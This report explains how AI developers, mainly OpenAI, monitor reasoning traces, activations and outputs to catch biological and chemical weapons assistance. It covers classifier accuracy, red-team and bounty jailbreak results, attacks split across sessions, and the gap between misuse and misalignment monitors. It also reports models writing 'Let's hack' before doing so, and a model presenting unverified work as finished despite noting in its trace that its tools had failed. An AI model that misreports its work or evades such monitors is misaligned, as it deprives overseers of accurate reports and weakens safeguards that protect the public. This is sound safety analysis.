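# Monitoring AI reasoning traces for dangerous biology and chemistry assistance

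## What a reasoning trace is and what a monitor can read

Companies that build large AI models train them to refuse requests for help making biological or chemical weapons. Because that training sometimes fails, the companies also run monitors, which are automated systems that check the traffic to and from a model and can block an answer, alert a human reviewer or start the process of banning an account. The strongest models now write out their working before they answer, and a monitor can read this working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, as well. It is still unclear whether reading the trace helps a monitor catch dangerous assistance it would otherwise miss, especially when the final answer looks harmless or the user has spread the request over many messages.

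### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the answer can draw on it. In the trace, the model breaks the question down and tries an approach, sometimes dropping it for another. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. A model with tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, can also reason between tool calls, so the trace of a long job is a series of passages with actions in between.

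The trace may reveal more than the answer because of how developers train these models, according to Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with about forty authors from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Training rewards the model for a good final answer and mostly doesn't score the trace. It therefore directly pushes the answer to look helpful and harmless, while the trace only has to help the model reach that answer. The trace may contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers.

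A model's architecture can also force it to write out some of its reasoning. In a Transformer, the design underlying nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers as the model works out each token. A calculation with more steps than the layers allow has to store its intermediate results in the text. Some of the working for a hard enough task must therefore appear in the trace, and people can usually read it because the model learned to write from human text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity of thinking out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where the model writes a trace it could have managed without. Monitoring that relies on propensity is less dependable. In biology, a long design problem probably needs the trace, whereas a question about why a cell culture failed may need little more than recall.

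Users usually don't see the raw reasoning trace. OpenAI does not release its models' raw reasoning, but developers can request a summary. According to *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, a different model writes the summary and no setting returns the original. On newer Claude models, even the summary is off by default. The user's software receives an empty field and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which Anthropic's servers can decrypt. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the raw thoughts.

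A developer can therefore run a monitor on the raw trace of its own model, while outsiders generally get a summary at most. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had intended to monitor summaries in its own cyber evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on the institute's long simulated cyberattack tasks.

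### What a monitor can be given

The trace is one of several things that a developer can feed to a monitor.

- The user's messages. These show what the person asked for and whatever reason they gave, true or not.
- The trace, raw or summarised.
- Tool calls and their results: searches, downloaded files, code that the model ran.
- The answer. This is what the user actually takes away.
- Internal activations, the numbers inside the model as it computes. A small classifier, often called a probe, can learn to recognise patterns in them without reading any text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers of this sort on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, where they can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.
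- The account's history, meaning earlier conversations, earlier flags and signs that several accounts belong to one person.

What a monitor catches depends on what it reads. OpenAI tested one monitor on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, giving it the trace alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything. The monitor did substantially better with the trace or with everything than with actions and outputs alone. But in some tests with broken tools, the model noted in its trace that the tools were unavailable, or planned to be open about it, and then presented unverified work as finished in the answer. A monitor reading only the trace could not detect this, which is a reason to read the trace and the answer together. These tests are a weak guide to how much the trace would add when a user wants help with a pathogen, because they mostly concern the model's own conduct and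 honesty.

### Two pairs of terms that are easy to confuse

"Reasoning monitor" can mean a monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace, or a monitor that is itself a reasoning model and thinks before it gives a verdict. OpenAI's system card for *ChatGPT agent*, a version of ChatGPT from July 2025 that browses the web and carries out tasks, uses the term in the latter sense for the second stage of a biology safeguard. OpenAI lists user messages, external tool calls and the final output as what the safeguard scans, but not the agent's reasoning trace. The same card reports the view of FAR.AI, an outside testing group, that the defences rely heavily on monitoring "during the reasoning and tool-use process". That could suggest the safeguard reads the trace, but it may mean only that the checks run while the agent is working.

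Korbak and colleagues use "chain-of-thought monitor" differently, to mean an automated system that reads another model's reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious. "Trace-reading monitor" is a less ambiguous name. A probe on activations is neither kind of monitor. A single system can be both, and Korbak and colleagues suggest building trace-reading monitors out of reasoning models.

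Misuse monitoring can also be confused with misalignment monitoring. The first is meant to detect users who want harmful help, and the second to detect a model acting against the intentions of its user or developer, for instance by deleting files without being asked. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reads chains of thought and actions in real time and can intervene. OpenAI applied it to all outside use of the model that involves tools. This monitor targets misalignment, so its use doesn't show whether OpenAI also reads traces for signs of a bioweapons request.

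Evidence about monitoring for model misbehavior applies only partly to monitoring for human misuse. When a model misbehaves, the intention is the model's own, so its trace is a natural place to look for it. Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. When a person misuses a model, the intention is the person's, and the model has only what the person reveals or what it can infer. But a model that a user has deceived has no motive of its own to hide its reasoning, so the risk that models will learn to conceal their plans is less of a concern for misuse.

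### Dual-use work, uplift and the case for precaution

Most of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate science and for causing harm. People use virology experiments and genetic engineering to develop vaccines, but could also use them to make a weapon. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the usual compromise. The company trains its models to refuse requests that are plainly about weapons. When the general public asks dual-use questions, the models are trained to give high-level explanations without the step-by-step detail or laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need.

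Whether an answer is dangerous depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. A paragraph that anyone can find in a textbook provides almost no uplift. Uplift also depends on who is asking. OpenAI's main threshold for concern, High, applies to a model that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats. A further threshold, Critical, covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

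Developers have applied safeguards without waiting for proof that their models pass such thresholds. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to that level and that small gains add up. By September 2026 the test results were stronger. GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On one of those three, a set of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, it scored 55.8%, compared with an average of 22.1% for 36 human virologists. On the fourth test, which asks for corrections to published protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the threshold of 54%.

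These written tests don't measure laboratory skill, though. Seven biosecurity experts tried a version of ChatGPT agent without its refusals. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI still calls its High classification precautionary and says that studies of people working in real laboratories may change it.

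Chemistry gets much less public attention than biology. OpenAI puts both fields in one risk category, prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm more severe, and uses the results as the indicator for both. All four tests behind Astra's High classification are biological, and the first stage of the ChatGPT agent safeguard checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Conclusions about chemical weapons are therefore drawn largely by analogy with biology.

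### What the trace might add

A trace can help a monitor by stating what a request is for. A user may ask a bare question, but while working out what the person needs, the model may describe the larger project that the question seems to belong to. The trace may even note that the stated purpose does not fit the details, though the model then answers anyway. A monitor that reads only the question and the answer would have to make these judgements itself.

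The trace can also hold detail that the answer omits. A model that has learned to keep its answers general may still work through the specifics before leaving them out. If the user never sees the raw trace, that detail gives no uplift, and the safeguard has arguably done its job. It is still informative. It indicates that the request called for hazardous knowledge and that the model had the knowledge to give, so that a slightly different request might get it. (It is also a reason for developers to keep raw traces from users. Anthropic gives the prevention of misuse as a purpose of its summaries.)

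*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts the failures of trace monitoring into three levels: the trace lacks the information the monitor needs, the trace contains the information in a form that neither people nor other models can easily follow, or the trace is clear and the monitor misjudges it. The first level is the most serious for misuse, because a successful lie produces a trace that adds almost nothing to the prompt. If a user gives a convincing but false account of a vaccine project, the model reasons as though the project were real, and its trace repeats the cover story at greater length. A monitor that trusts the trace might even become more confident that the request is harmless.

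A trace can also be incomplete without any deception. Korbak and colleagues stress that a trace represents only part of the computation behind an answer, and that not every dangerous act requires much reasoning. A model that knows a fact can state it without writing out any reasoning. As models learn to do more in their activations, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning, and measurements on recent models suggest this is already happening.

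### The two hard cases

An answer that openly describes how to make a weapon is relatively easy to catch. To be worth monitoring, a trace would have to help in two harder situations.

An answer can look harmless even when the user is dangerous. Sometimes it is harmless because the model declined the sensitive part, but the monitor still needs to catch a user who will try again. At other times the answer is sound laboratory advice, identical to what a vaccine researcher would want, and is dangerous only because of who is asking and what they already have. A monitor can't distinguish that user from the researcher by reading the answer alone. It can by reading the trace if the model has connected the request to those facts about the user, but probably not if the model has accepted an innocent explanation.

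The other is decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. OpenAI describes it most clearly for hacking, where a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. For biology, the company expects attackers to probe persistently. It worries less about any single answer that slips through, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. If so, a monitor has many chances to detect an attacker, provided that something links the separate requests.

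A trace can show the connection between requests only if the model can see them. Within one conversation, the model can normally see earlier messages and may comment on where they are heading. It cannot always see its own earlier reasoning. In OpenAI's developer API, models before GPT-5.6 dropped reasoning from previous turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models keep it where it is available. In a new conversation, the model cannot see earlier ones unless the product provides some memory, and it cannot see conversations from another account. A monitor that reads traces one conversation at a time can therefore miss patterns that span conversations, just as one that reads answers can. Finding them requires analyzing activity across a whole account or several accounts. OpenAI describes automated systems for GPT-5.6 that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

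### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Published results on monitors use a few standard measures. Recall is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hazardous. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. When hazardous cases are rare, a monitor can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because the harmless cases it flags can outnumber the hazardous ones.

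Suppose a hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are hazardous. Its monitor has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |

The monitor raises about 1,009 flags and 9 of them are right, a precision of just under 1%. In general, if *h* is the share of conversations that are hazardous,

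precision = (recall × *h*) / (recall × *h* + false positive rate × (1 − *h*)).

Perfect recall would hardly change the result, giving 10 correct flags in 1,010. A false positive rate ten times lower would raise precision to about 8%. A precision figure therefore means little without the mix of cases it was measured on. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent had a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately difficult set of examples, so that figure can't be assumed to hold for ordinary traffic.

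The harm done by false flags depends on what happens after a flag. If the system blocks one answer, a thousand users in a million are inconvenienced, and OpenAI says it accepts some wrongly blocked answers in exchange for higher recall. If every flag goes to a human expert, the expert reads about 112 conversations for each real case. Automatically banning users on their first flag would be indefensible, because nearly all of the bans would be mistakes.

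Repeated requests change the odds of being caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a monitor catches only half of all hazardous messages and that an attacker needs ten answers. If the misses were independent, all ten would get through about once in a thousand attempts. They are not independent when the attacker has found one technique that works every time, which is why developers put so much effort into finding universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the safeguards on many different prohibited requests. Repetition is also a problem for an honest virologist, who asks about pathogens every day in questions that look more suspicious than the average user's, so false flags build up on the same account.

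## OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor in ChatGPT agent

In April 2025, three months before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI put an earlier biology monitor on two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had assessed both models as below its High threshold. Their system card describes the monitor only briefly, as a "safety-focused reasoning monitor" that could block a response and was similar to the one on GPT-4o's image generator. According to OpenAI (2025), the image monitor is a reasoning model trained on the company's content policies, and it judges a picture after the generator has made it. If the biology monitor worked the same way, it judged finished answers.

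### The 98.7% figure for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses. The red-teamers worked for about 1,000 hours and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated its blocking logic on those conversations and found that the monitor would have caught 305 of them, a recall of 98.7%.

OpenAI published no precision figure alongside the recall figure, and a monitor that blocked every question about biology would also have scored close to 100% on this test. The sample is also fairly small. With 4 misses in 309 conversations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because that range assumes the conversations were independent, and a red-teamer who finds something that works will probably use it again.

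A bigger problem is that OpenAI ran the simulation on conversations that had already ended. A real attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again, learning a little from each block. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation and relies on additional human monitoring to deal with such adaptive attacks.

Two months later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, set a much higher standard in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He said the systems needed something like "near perfection", and that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient. He also expected automated detection to miss some harmful uses, and wanted human monitoring and enforcement to catch them before they caused harm. That same month, OpenAI wrote that running early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3 had helped it fix problems in its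 human review process.

### The threat model

ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. From then on, the case for releasing a model depended on its safeguards, and OpenAI had to explain what those safeguards were meant to stop. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) therefore includes a threat model, which describes two ways people might misuse the model. In the first, which corresponds to the High threshold, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, which outside experts added, the model directly helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat.

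OpenAI and its advisers worked through how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon, looking for the critical steps. A step counted as critical if failing at it would make an attacker give up or lose a lot of time, if many kinds of attacker, from states to lone individuals, would face it, and if AI would be central to completing it. They also listed weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems that an attacker might exploit, including jailbreaks, gaps in the content policy, the use of several accounts and the return of banned users.

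OpenAI concluded from this exercise that an attacker would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. Much of the later design depends on this estimate, because a long attack gives the company time to notice the account. OpenAI says its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. The estimate seems most reliable for novices. An expert stuck on one problem might need only a few good answers, and their questions would presumably look much like any other scientist's.

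### Three classes of content

OpenAI also developed a taxonomy of biological content from the threat model, and uses it to train the AI model, run the monitor and select accounts for human review. It published what it calls the most important parts of the taxonomy.

| Class | What it covers | Ordinary users | Vetted users (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real bioweapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
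| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, propagate, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent | No actionable detail | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work | Answer | Answer |

The high-risk dual-use class applies regardless of the user's purpose, and OpenAI says it includes work on vaccines and medicines. A user who invents a vaccine project is therefore refused the same detail as a user who really has one. Withholding laboratory advice from the general public and separately vetting the scientists who need it is one way to deal with advice that looks harmless, because OpenAI then doesn't have to work out who is asking. However, legitimate researchers who haven't been vetted can't get the advice, and, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the risk moves to the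 vetting itself.

A taxonomy like this also makes the reasoning trace less useful to a monitor. The monitor classifies a response by what it would enable someone to do, and most of the evidence for that is in the response itself. The trace would be more useful if the policy depended on the user's intentions.

### From a message to a ban

The monitor is separate from the agent's trained refusals. It runs on all the agent's traffic in real time, at several points in each conversation turn.

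Text goes first to a topical classifier, a fast model that flags content about biology. The system passes flagged content to the reasoning monitor, a slower and more capable model that determines which class of the taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and therefore whether it is safe to show the user. Most people never ask the agent about biology, so the reasoning monitor has to process only a small part of the traffic.

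Under OpenAI's June 2025 plan, a blocked response triggers an automated review, and people step in when necessary. For ChatGPT agent, the company also uses automated systems and human reviewers, including biothreat experts, to scan conversations for users who are trying to create a biological threat. It bans such users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and in extreme cases may notify law enforcement.

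OpenAI also has a team that repairs failures reported through social media, the company's own traffic and a bounty programme. The team may check that an attack is reproducible and that the monitors missed it, then patch the automated systems, update the policy or ask for the model to be retrained. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get through all ten of its test questions from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several jailbreaks. A year later OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public learns how often they succeed only if OpenAI publishes it.

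### The two stages' scores

OpenAI tested the topical classifier on a mix of prompts and responses that resembles real traffic. It calls the labels synthetic, which presumably means that another model produced them. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold for a recall of at least 0.95 and measured a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of what the classifier passed to the reasoning monitor was unrelated to biology. These false positives do little harm, since the reasoning monitor then checks them.

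OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a harder set of examples. Some were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The monitor's recall was 0.838 and its precision was 0.647. These results aren't comparable with the 98.7% that OpenAI reported in April, because the earlier monitor would by definition have scored zero on the jailbreaks it had missed.

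The system blocks a hazardous response only if both stages recognise it. If the stages make their mistakes independently, overall recall is 0.960 × 0.838, or about 0.80. The independence assumption makes little difference. If both figures held for the same set of hazardous responses, overall recall would be between 0.798, if the stages never missed the same response, and 0.838, if the monitor missed everything that the classifier missed.

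The 0.80 is only illustrative because the two figures come from different sets. The classifier's 0.960 is for biology of all kinds, most of it harmless. The classifier may do better on requests plainly about dangerous pathogens, and worse when someone disguises the subject. The monitor's 0.838 is for cases that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so its recall on ordinary hazardous requests is probably higher. An attacker who had studied the system could push it lower.

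The agent's own training is a further safeguard. OpenAI tested the agent without the monitor on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 87.9% of the responses were safe. On a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic, the figure was 96.9%. Combining the 87.9% with the 0.80 would suggest that about 2.4% of the red-teamers' prompts lead to an unsafe answer that reaches the user. This estimate assumes that the agent and the monitor fail independently, which is doubtful. Both are reasoning models from the same company, and a request worded in a way that gets past one could well get past the other.

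OpenAI used the same two monitoring models for GPT-5 in August 2025. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reprinted the ChatGPT agent scores and said it had not tested the monitors further. The scores therefore don't show how well the monitors judged what GPT-5 wrote, although red-teaming of GPT-5 gives some indication.

### What the red-teamers got through

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. They tested a version of the product that already included early forms of the monitoring, and tried to score as high as possible on a rubric that followed the threat model. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing, including 25 complaints that the agent had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 had scores above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological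 risk.

OpenAI says that before the release it either patched the safeguard failure in each of these 16 cases or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many it allowed. In those cases, a specialist using a scoring guide disagreed with the company's policy, and the content remains available. OpenAI lists such grey areas among its remaining risks, but believes that its policy errs on the side of caution.

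The UK AI Security Institute had much better access than an ordinary attacker, because OpenAI gave it the text of the content policy and let it read the monitors' reasoning. The institute began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, all of which OpenAI patched.

The institute's work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Some of the faults were in the product's configuration, where harmful content could get in or out without triggering moderation, so improving the monitor's judgement would not have fixed them. OpenAI reports that the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end of the work, developing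 a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one.

That defence depends more on bans than on blocking, and OpenAI had switched off bans for the institute's tests. OpenAI tested enforcement separately by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. Every red-teamer active on those days ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but red-teamers attack the system all day and have little reason to be discreet. OpenAI doesn't report how many honest biologists were in the same queue, or how long it would take before a patient attacker was placed there.

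Tests of GPT-5 show more clearly what the monitor adds when the model itself fails. On Gray Swan's public red-teaming platform, participants made 28,367 attempts and filed 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 examples OpenAI reviewed, and the other two were grader errors that contained no dangerous content. Participants hit a block every four messages on average. In a separate campaign, 19 specialists with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours testing GPT-5 through the developer API and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Only 3 contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those too.

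More determined testers did get past it. The UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the system card. OpenAI reported that FAR.AI found a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring but made the answers substantially worse, and that FAR.AI found nothing that evaded all the safeguards and still produced high-quality output. FAR.AI wrote in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had managed "to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability before release. Both accounts may describe the same attack. If so, it is unclear how bad the answers were, because neither organization quantified the loss in quality.

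In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's openness and cited the external red-teaming and the detailed ChatGPT agent system card as examples for other developers.

### Did the monitor read the reasoning trace?

The ChatGPT agent system card describes the monitoring in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its list of what the two stages scan covers user messages, external tool calls and the final output, but not the agent's reasoning trace. Yet in a paragraph on FAR.AI's 40 hours of tests, the system card describes the safety mechanisms as relying heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, and calls this "a potential single point of failure if compromised".

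According to the rest of the paragraph, monitoring the reasoning as well as the final output is more robust because the monitor can take into account the model's intent when it processes the request. This makes sense only if the monitor has some access to the reasoning, so "during" seems to refer to more than when the checks run.

Other passages don't settle whether the monitor reads the agent's reasoning. OpenAI warns that users might briefly see hazardous information in a summary of that reasoning, or in the visible record of the agent's actions, before the system blocks the final answer. But a monitor may read text that it doesn't block in time. The reasoning that OpenAI shared with the UK institute came from the monitors, not the agent. The GPT-5 system card, published a month later, repeats the same list, again without the trace.

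Whichever description is right, the published scores aren't enough to tell whether the trace helped. OpenAI gives only one recall figure and one precision figure for the reasoning monitor. Measuring the trace's contribution would require running the monitor on the same hard cases with and without the trace, and OpenAI has published no such comparison for this system.

FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. Overall, it concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the comparable models it had tested.

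### The novice quiz

The red-teamers in these campaigns were skilled, so OpenAI also tested what an unskilled person could get from ChatGPT agent. It had people without a background in biology take two one-hour quizzes, one about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. A first wave of experienced red-teamers checked the method, and a second wave consisted of contractors trained in other sciences or in engineering. After at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, each person took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about how to create the toxin or pathogen, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

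| Quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the agent's effect exceeded that size and obtained p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. The reverse test, of whether the effect was below 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. OpenAI's conclusion that the agent had no large effect in this setting is therefore reasonable, though only barely for abrin.

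A moderate effect remains quite possible. Based on the published margins of error, and treating the groups as separate samples, the agent could have lowered the novices' average abrin score by up to about 3 percentage points or raised it by up to about 15, which would be an increase of a third. For anthrax, the range is from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11.

The participants used a pre-release version of the product, presumably with its safeguards on. A low gain might mean that the safeguards blocked the useful parts of the agent's answers, or that the agent added little to what participants could find in an hour with a search engine. A third group using a version of the agent without refusals or monitoring would have helped distinguish these explanations.

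### Leakage across many sessions

OpenAI cites the quiz again in its discussion of remaining risks. One such risk is that a user could ask for gradually more detail, or gather harmless pieces of information in separate sessions and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI rates this risk as low, "as demonstrated by our novice uplift safeguard test", and it made the same argument for GPT-5 the following month.

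The quiz provides some evidence about gradual leakage. For an hour, participants could ask the agent anything in any order, so they could start with general questions and work towards specific ones. If this easily drew out hazardous detail, scores with the agent should have been clearly higher, but on the anthrax quiz they were no higher.

The quiz is much weaker evidence about leakage across sessions, because one hour leaves little room for separate sessions. In OpenAI's threat model, an attacker probes for weeks or months. The seven biosecurity experts who tried the agent without its refusals similarly concluded that the real threat is a resourceful novice who is willing to persist, which the contractors had no time to do. The quiz also included no experts, though expert attackers are one of the two pathways OpenAI says it guards against, and an expert is better placed to recognise which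 harmless pieces belong together.

The design gives another reason for doubt, because the reasoning monitor places each response in the taxonomy and lets low-risk material through. If an attacker can assemble something dangerous from low-risk pieces, the monitor will allow every piece while working as intended. Better recall would not help, because the monitor would have classified each piece correctly.

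The reasoning trace could not have filled this gap in ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had disabled the agent's memory at launch to stop attackers from using hidden instructions on web pages to steal data from it. Without memory, the trace could not show that a question completed one the user had asked the week before. OpenAI could have defended its low rating by pointing out that it scans conversations for users to ban, but the only enforcement test it reports involved red-teamers whose individual requests were already suspicious.

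Some evidence also suggests that the risk was real before these safeguards existed. The Next Web reports that by 2024, OpenAI's internal testing had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. Those tests used older models with weaker protection, so they don't show that the same approach worked on ChatGPT agent. The outlet also describes hundreds of users who began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded its capabilities. Biology and terrorism experts who reviewed some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts after the users had received their answers.

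## The safeguards on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent and built other safeguards around it over the following year. The largest additions came with GPT-5.6, a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, went to a limited set of trusted organizations on 26 June 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. General release followed in July, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. OpenAI treats all four models as High in biology and chemistry.

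### From internal states to a blocked answer

The main addition is a set of activation classifiers, or probes. OpenAI introduced them on Sol and Terra, but not on Luna, and kept them for Astra. It trains a separate set for each model because activation patterns differ between models, and uses them for what it calls higher-risk use cases.

While the model is generating, the classifiers check for patterns that suggest it is about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks it. If it isn't, the text resumes. Because a false alarm causes only a short delay, OpenAI can presumably make these classifiers quite sensitive. The pause also helps with a weakness that OpenAI had admitted in ChatGPT agent, whose users might glimpse hazardous information before the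 monitor blocked the final answer.

OpenAI doesn't specify what the separate check reads, or whether the classifiers already run while the model is writing its reasoning trace. If they do, they get a signal from the model's internal states as it reasons, without reading the trace. That signal could remain useful even if the trace left out the important part. It might not help if a user lied convincingly, because the model's internal states may be much the same whether a vaccine project is real or invented.

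Every conversation also goes through the two-stage monitor, whose topical classifiers now cover chemistry and hacking as well as biology. All the models use an updated version of the older classifier, and Sol, Terra and Astra also use one based on activations. Content flagged by any classifier goes to the second stage.

Combining classifiers in this way raises recall but lowers precision, so the second stage has to process more harmless conversations. ChatGPT agent's topical classifier missed 4% of the biology content in its test. If OpenAI added a second classifier that also missed 4% and made its mistakes independently, the two together would miss 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. In practice their mistakes will overlap to some extent, but one classifier uses text and the other uses activations, so the second may detect a subject that the wording disguises from the first.

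OpenAI now calls the second-stage reasoning model a safety reasoner. It still classifies responses by the threat taxonomy. It resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's publicly released model for sorting content according to a written policy.

OpenAI made this stage stricter than the model's own training to withhold some dual-use laboratory help that the model might otherwise give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. The policy applies whatever the user's reasons, even though much of that help would look like ordinary scientific advice.

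### Which monitor reads the reasoning trace

Astra's misalignment monitor checks for signs that the model is going beyond what its user wanted, such as by moving sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes nobody requested. OpenAI states that this monitor reviews the chain of thought, along with the model's actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, also describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior.

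OpenAI says its misuse monitor for biology and chemistry "scans messages in the conversation" and covers relevant prompts and generations. The safety reasoner then classifies "a particular generated response". OpenAI doesn't mention the chain of thought in this description, although it discusses the misalignment monitor's use of it a few paragraphs earlier.

| | Misalignment monitor | Misuse monitor |
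|---|---|---|
| Looks for | A model exceeding its user's instructions | Prohibited biological, chemical or cyber help |
| Stated input | Chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs | Messages, prompts and generations |
| Coverage | Astra's outside use with tools | All conversations |
| Timing | Alongside the work | Real time, able to block a response |
| Possible result | Pause or end the conversation | Block the response |

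The misalignment monitor would be a poor substitute for a misuse monitor because it flags departures from the model's instructions. If a user asks for help with a pathogen and Astra provides it, Astra has followed its instructions and the monitor has nothing to flag. The monitor also covers only work that involves tools, but a user can get laboratory advice in an ordinary chat.

Its existence does show that OpenAI can run a trace-reading monitor on its customers' traffic while keeping its promise not to retain some customers' data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the effect on computing costs significant. So if the biology monitor doesn't read traces, OpenAI has chosen that for reasons of cost, speed or usefulness.

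Speed is a plausible reason. The misalignment monitor works alongside the model, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. A delay would be worse in biology, where the answer itself may be the harm and can't be taken back once the user has read it. But the trace comes before the answer, so a monitor could begin reading it before there was anything to block. A slower trace-reading monitor could also help the people who decide whether to ban an account. OpenAI found that Astra's traces are less monitorable than Sol's, which may have made either use less attractive.

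In its public documents, OpenAI describes a monitor that reads reasoning traces for misalignment, but not one that reads them for biological or chemical misuse. This doesn't show that OpenAI never reads traces for signs of a biological threat. "Messages" and "generations" are loose terms, and a model generates its reasoning traces too. The public account is also a summary of an internal safeguards report, with details that might help attackers removed, and the exact input to a monitor could easily be one of those details.

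OpenAI has since added two appendices to the Astra card, but neither directly addresses this question. The first covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released on 22 September with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI introduced the outside misalignment monitor only with Astra, so it may not cover these two models. The second, from 29 September, covers dots, which are always-on agents powered by Astra, and focuses on the risks of long-running work that the agent starts by itself.

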